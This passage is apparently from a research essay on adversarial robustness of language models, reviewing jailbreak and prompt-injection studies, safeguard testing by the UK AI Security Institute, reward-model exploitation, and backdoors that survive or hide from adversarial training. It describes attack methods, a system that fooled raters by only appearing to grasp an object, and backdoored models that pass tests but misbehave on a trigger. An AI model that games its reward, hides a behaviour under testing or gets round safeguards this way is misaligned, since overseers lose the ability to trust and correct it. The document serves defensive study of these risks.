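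Longer reasoning protected the model best when its task was unambiguous. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker tried to change its answer. For almost any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the model answered questions from web pages containing hidden instructions. In some cases, a little reasoning initially made attacks more successful, because the model needed it to do what the attacker wanted.

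Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. Against 35 known jailbreaks, the models became steadily more robust as they reasoned for longer. But when an automated attacker could revise its request after each failure, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues blame this on unclear rules. The attacker often found a version of the request that the model could reasonably answer under OpenAI's policies, even though the automated grader counted the answer as harmful. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule to an unusual case, but it cannot settle what an ambiguous rule should mean. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the result hard to interpret, since some of the attacker's recorded successes may have been harmless.

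Human attackers provided a clearer test. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules while it used one of five levels of reasoning, and they did not know which. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks for each level. The researchers then tried each attack at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
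|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per new successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning roughly halved the success rate of existing attacks and doubled the work needed to find new ones, but testers still found 20 new attacks at every level. Between levels 2 and 4, existing attacks became less successful, while finding new ones took about the same number of attempts. With only 20 new attacks per level, small differences could be due to chance.

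Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One attack reduced how long the model reasoned, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on the larger o1-preview. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Tong Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the models' reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Over that range, QwQ-32B went from resisting about 35% of prompt injections to resisting about 75%. Its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Resistance to harmful requests barely changed,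 as OpenAI had also found.

These gains are modest for the compute involved. Going from 100 to 16,000 tokens is a little over seven doublings, so each doubling multiplied QwQ-32B's odds of resisting a prompt injection by about 1.3. The figures for the strongest cyclic attacks in Go were similar, between 1.2 and 1.5 per doubling of visits. But the Go adversaries had trained specifically against their victims, while Wu and colleagues used ready-made sets of attacks, so an attacker who adapted to QwQ-32B might have reduced its gains further.

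Wu and colleagues' main objection concerns who can see the reasoning. OpenAI hides it, but many open models show it. A secret or harmful passage may appear in the intermediate steps even if the final answer leaves it out. If each token has a probability p of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

when the tokens are independent. With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

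The experiments showed the same pattern. When Wu and colleagues judged only the reasoning, the share of prompt injections that one 14-billion-parameter model resisted fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They stress that this doesn't always mean real harm. An attacker who wants a secret gains from seeing it in the reasoning, but one who wants the model to send an email gains nothing if the model only considers sending it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models use outside tools while they reason.

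*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training, and that model size did not explain the difference. The paper suggests as an explanation that a model can reason its way to a safe answer only if the attacked input is similar enough to its training data for the model to understand it. If so, reasoning and adversarial training work better together than either does alone. Search in Go has a comparable limit, because the network that guides it misjudges rings.

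### Safeguards on deployed systems

Companies protect their public models with several layers of defence, including training models to refuse harmful requests and using separate filters to block harmful conversations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is the best public record of how long these defences hold. The institute, a government body, had by then tested more than 30 leading systems, but not the safeguards of all of them.

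Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. They had found one in every system whose safeguards they tested, so the success rate of adaptive attacks had not fallen, but the effort required had risen sharply. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat another released six months later.

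That comparison involves only two systems, and the first attack was quick because the expert could use a publicly known method, while the second required a new one. Some of the increase in time therefore came from removing an easy, known attack. If someone published the new method and the developer did not fix the weakness, the next attacker might again need only minutes.

Xander Davies, who leads this work at the institute, gives more examples in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvements to deliberate investment by companies, for example in separate filters, and not to models becoming more intelligent.

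The institute's data support this. In a public attack competition, more capable models tended to resist attacks better, but differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Compute that makes a model more capable therefore seems to do little for its security unless the developer also devotes resources to defence. Davies also expects attacks to become more sophisticated, because they have done so each time defences improved.

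Results from 2026 are mixed. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Six hours is close to the earlier seven, but the two tests covered different kinds of misuse, so they don't show whether progress has stalled.

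*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from FAR.AI, the research organisation where most of Howe and colleagues' team worked, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while the attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. These models came out in the same period, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its security. As with the stalled adversaries in chess and Go, the failed attacks do not show that a longer or different attack would also fail.

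Attacks may also become easier without any change in the models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research agents discovered attack algorithms that outperform the best previous ones, so attackers can replace some expert labour with compute.

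## What this means for adversarially training general AI systems

Adversarial training is worth doing whether or not exploitability eventually disappears. But the answer affects when developers can stop, and whether they can ever rely on adversarial training alone.

### Two policies

If exploitability keeps shrinking with more compute, developers should keep finding attacks and training against them until a successful attack takes more resources than any attacker has. They don't need to remove every flaw. Cryptography has reached roughly this point, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave and others at FAR.AI. Codebreakers broke many ciphers in the Second World War, and the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. The standard that replaced it in 2001 has withstood wide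 scrutiny.

Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try, but adds almost no computation for the user. AI systems have so far lacked this advantage. In Howe and colleagues' experiments on language models, the compute needed to attack grew more slowly than the compute used for defence. A developer might still make attacks require more compute than a given attacker has, but only by using disproportionately more compute on defence.

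To deter attackers, the cost of finding an attack also has to exceed the total they could gain by reusing it. An attack that costs $1 million to find is still worth finding if someone can then use it 1,000 times and gain $5,000 each time.

If exploitability is permanent, adversarial training only raises this price. Developers then also need to:

- limit access, so that fewer people can attack and each gets fewer attempts
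- detect attacks while they are happening
- update the system when they learn of a new attack
- make sure that no single failure is catastrophic

For the last of these, the essay borrows the principle of least privilege from computer security. A program that has only the permissions it needs can do little damage if an attacker takes it over. The developer still has to secure some trusted core, but that is easier than securing everything.

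In the essay, robustness counts as solved when nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, a much weaker requirement than zero exploitability. In its example, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing. Stickers on road signs cause it to give 3 points for circling the block. The attack wastes the passenger's time but hurts nobody.

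The extra protections also make sense for someone who believes in the shrinking debt, because systems remain exploitable until developers have paid it off.

### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a success rate of 0.1%, this is about 1% for 10 attempts and 63% for 1,000. To reduce the chance from 63% to about 1%, the developer would have to either lower the success rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%, or limit the attacker to 10 attempts.

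Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one in 1,000 phrasings of a request always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one phrasing at random and keeps repeating it has a 0.1% chance of ever succeeding, while one who tries all 1,000 is certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed sooner.

Rare failures also matter when nobody is attacking. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer would give one a day, on average, if it received a million queries a day.

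They also measured what happens when someone simply asks again. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer:

| Model | Single most predictable answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
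| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and the chance that it wrongly flags a request also grows with the number of answers it judges. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests. But if the judge's error rate was similar for every model, Olmo's result shows that errors can account for at most about 18% of requests, so most of the increase for Llama and Qwen is real.

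Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, then give each answer less weight to compensate. If the altered model gives an answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. However, harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

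*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often severe behaviour occurs across a chosen range of prompts, even for commercial models that outsiders can only query. The estimates agreed with direct sampling where the researchers could compare the two, but the researchers did not validate estimates of much smaller probabilities. A rate for typical prompts also does not show what a determined attacker could achieve.

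A simple model in Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* shows how much reassurance clean tests can give. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, and a system passes n tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in its next m uses is

m/(n + m + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of a failure is about 0.1% over the next 1,000 uses and about 50% over the next million. These estimates hold only if the uses resemble the tests, and an attacker will look for uses that don't.

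### How far the comparison with Go holds

Go should be one of the easier domains in which to build a robust system. Gleave and others chose to study it partly because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. A Go program is built solely to withstand an opponent, while a general system has many other aims. Go also has fixed rules, at most a few hundred legal moves per turn, and a clear loser. A language model can receive almost any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.

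Go has no conflict in principle between ordinary and worst-case play, since a perfect strategy guarantees the best result against every opponent. By contrast, a language model that refuses more requests may resist more jailbreaks but also turn away people with good reasons for asking. The FAR.AI essay calls this kind of loss a "robustness tax". Its example is a 2022 image classifier with strong protection against small alterations, which labelled 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, a level that unprotected classifiers had reached four years earlier. In practice, adversarial training can also weaken a Go program's ordinary play, as nine rounds of it did to v9.

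The failures in Go are therefore a bad sign for general systems. In *Beyond the Board*, a summary of its attempts to defend Go programs, FAR.AI also expects robustness to be even harder to achieve in more complicated settings.

But the developer of a general system can update a model on its own servers as soon as it notices an attack, an option the Go programs lacked in these experiments. In Go, training against a known attack took far less compute than finding a new one. That helps a developer who waits for attackers to find the flaws, but waiting is reasonable only if the first successful attack does limited damage.

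Companies can also limit how many queries each account makes and ban people who seem to be attacking. These measures work less well if attackers open many accounts, or if they develop an attack on a similar model and it carries over.

Finally, KataGo has to respond to any legal move, but a language model can decline a suspicious request or pass it to a person. A separate filter can also block the request. The filter may have gaps, but the attacker has to get past both the filter and the model.

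None of these options helps much once a developer has publicly released a model's weights, because the developer can no longer update every copy, count attempts or refuse inputs. In this respect, an open-weight model is much like KataGo.

The analogy may also fail because KataGo knows only Go positions. A person who understands one ring attack can usually stop the others, and a general system might apply an explanation in the same way. The FAR.AI essay similarly suggests that the weaknesses of 2023 systems might have been signs of incompetence that would go away as AI improved. It also notes that intelligence does not always protect people from manipulation, since some have given up their possessions or even their lives to cults. Models have become much more capable since 2023, but testers still find jailbreaks, so greater ability has not been enough so far to remove these weaknesses.

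### When the attacker is the system being trained

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the language model will tend to learn to give answers of that kind. The language model then acts as an adversary and the reward model as its victim, although nobody intended an attack.

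Gleave and others worry about this more than about outsiders attacking a system that is otherwise safe, because a successful exploit changes what the main system learns to do. Reward models for language models have given high ratings to gibberish, for example. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then maximises the average of

r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

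At the optimum, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model, respectively, give an answer y, r(y) is the predicted rating of that answer, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the original model gives a good answer one time in 100 and a piece of gibberish one time in a million. The reward model rates the good answer 8 and mistakenly rates the gibberish 10. If β is 1, the trained model is about 1,350 times more likely to give the good answer than the gibberish. If β is 0.1, the gibberish is almost 50,000 times more likely than the good answer. A weaker penalty allows more improvement, but also more exploitation of the reward model's mistakes.

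Most protections against outside attackers don't work against a model in training. The developer can't ban the model or limit its attempts, because every answer used in training needs a rating. People can correct the reward model as training goes on, but only if they notice the problem. The FAR.AI essay mentions a system that fooled human raters during training by only appearing to grasp an object.

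According to the essay, the risk is lower when a model only imitates human examples, or when developers use a tool to check a finished system rather than to train it. But a developer who adjusts the training and tries again after every failed check gives a flawed system several chances to pass. If a flawed system has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries.

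A commenter on the essay argues that a reward model only has to be accurate for the kinds of answers the current model gives, rather than withstand every attack, and that new human ratings can keep it accurate as those answers change. Developers would then need more ratings if robustness is poor, but larger models seem to need fewer. The commenter also points to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

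The reply in the same discussion is that the number of ratings could become impractical if people had to correct most exploits one by one. This is more likely when developers want a model to go beyond the human abilities it has already learned, since that may take much more training than people can supply new ratings for. The commenter's argument seems strong for work that people can judge quickly and reliably, but it is weaker when other AI systems must judge the work, because those systems can be exploited too.

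One proposed safeguard is to correct the reward model and also undo what the main model learned by exploiting it. Developers would train the main model for a while, collect human ratings of its answers and use them to update the reward model. They would then return the main model to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training with the better reward model. The reward model could make a mistake once, as long as it did not repeat the mistake after the update. Repeating the training would take more compute.

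### Training that hides a behaviour

Adversarial training can make a system look safer than it is. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. One trigger was any sign in the prompt that the year was 2024. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that adversarial training could strengthen such a backdoor instead of removing it.

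This can happen because the adversary doesn't know the trigger. If it finds only inputs that resemble the trigger, the model can avoid penalties by learning to distinguish them from the real one. The model then stops showing the harmful behaviour in tests but still shows it when the real trigger appears in use.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive adversarial training, but not that one is likely to arise by itself. The backdoor's survival also depended on details of the training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later replication with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. From their results, the researchers predict that a kind of training the 2024 team did not try would have removed the original backdoor. This prediction still needs a direct test, because the replication used models that already had safety training, while the 2024 team used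 Claude models trained only to be helpful.

A defence can also suppress the exact behaviour that a test checks for but leave very similar behaviour in place. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, examined a defence called circuit breakers, which changes a model's internal response to harmful inputs. In automatic tests, the defence appeared to disrupt a backdoor that made the model declare its hatred. But the researchers read the answers and found that the model sometimes still expressed hatred in garbled, slightly different words.

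Backdoors may be easier to detect from inside the model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that several kinds of backdoor activate some of the same internal features in models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. A detector trained on these features also recognised backdoors it was not trained on. This is encouraging for monitoring, but researchers had planted all of these backdoors, and a hidden behaviour that arose another way might not share the features.

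### Looking for failures without finding the inputs

Adversarial training also has a problem if the adversary cannot construct the input that causes a failure. Hubinger's essay gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a large number, the product of two primes that nobody had found when Hubinger wrote. A model could behave well until it sees the two primes, which it could check by multiplying them. No adversary could trigger the failure during training without first factoring the number, but someone might publish the factors years later.

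Christiano's proposal, relaxed adversarial training, lets the adversary describe a situation without producing it. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" would be enough. An overseer, which could combine people with copies of the model, then estimates how the model would behave. Hubinger's version penalises the model according to

P(the description fits an input during use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, if it fits)

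If the factors have a 10% chance of occurring and the model would then have a 50% chance of behaving unacceptably, the combined probability is 5%. Weighting by probability also keeps the adversary from winning by describing situations that will almost certainly never occur.

The aim of adversarial training here is to rule out unacceptable behaviour, not every error. Christiano wants a standard of acceptable behaviour that does not make the original task much harder. People should also be satisfied with a system that always meets the standard and performs well on average. Deceiving the developer might fail this standard, but an honest mistake would not.

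The second probability is the hard one to estimate. The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can produce, so it needs to understand the model's internal workings well enough to predict what the model would do. The model may also be deceptive, and if the overseer is partly made of copies of it, those copies may be deceptive too. Hubinger presents the idea as a research agenda, which would have to solve these problems among others.

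### Attacks inside the network

Latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go, is a more practical way to avoid searching for inputs, because it attacks values inside the network. In the RSA example, such an attack might reproduce the internal state that the factors would cause, without knowing the factors. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version:

1. Run a prompt through part of the model.
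2. Find a small change to the internal values that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely.
3. Train the model to give a harmless answer despite this change.

The size of the change has to have a limit, because a large enough change could force almost any answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this together with similar attacks on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of the input. One jailbreak, which writes the beginning of the model's answer for it, succeeded 49% of the time against Llama-3-8B. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 14%, and the combined method to 7%. On an older model, the combined method matched or beat training against text attacks on nearly every measure, with less than 1/700 as many passes through the network.

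They also tried to remove five backdoors without using the triggers. Ordinary training on human preferences had little effect on most of them and strengthened one. Adding latent attacks greatly reduced the harmful behaviour in all five cases.

The improved models still had weaknesses. The researchers could jailbreak one by pretending to study history and asking how people made petrol bombs. They also used several methods to make models forget dangerous knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on only two examples. This restored about 75% of the lost performance in models without latent training and 60% in models with it, which means much of the knowledge had been suppressed rather than erased. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

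Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation such training requires and to explain why it helps. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes how researchers turned to attacking embeddings, and then deeper layers, because searching for text attacks takes so much computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training against larger changes to the embeddings lowers an upper limit on the errors that ordinary input attacks can cause.

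*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training against short adversarial strings also protects against much longer ones, up to a length that can grow with the square of the training length. KataGo's training on rings lacked this kind of generalisation, though a longer string of the same kind is a smaller change than an entirely new attack.

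Easley and Farquhar criticise latent adversarial training for assuming that all the important attacks lie within a fixed distance of the model's normal internal values. Their method instead trains the model to represent harmful instructions internally as if they were harmless. In the adversarial version, the first third of the network learns to get harmful instructions past the defence, and the middle third learns to neutralise them. The two parts take turns training, much like the victims and adversaries in the nine rounds of Go.

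This method blocked more than 99% of attacks from one automated jailbreak algorithm. Without using the trigger, it also removed a backdoor from the 2024 experiment that made a model write insecure code. After training, the model's code was as secure as that of a model without the backdoor. The defender still has to anticipate the kind of harm an attacker might want, since the training needs examples of it.

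The jailbreak test also assumed that an attacker could try only 2 to 10 candidate attacks per request on the live system. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.
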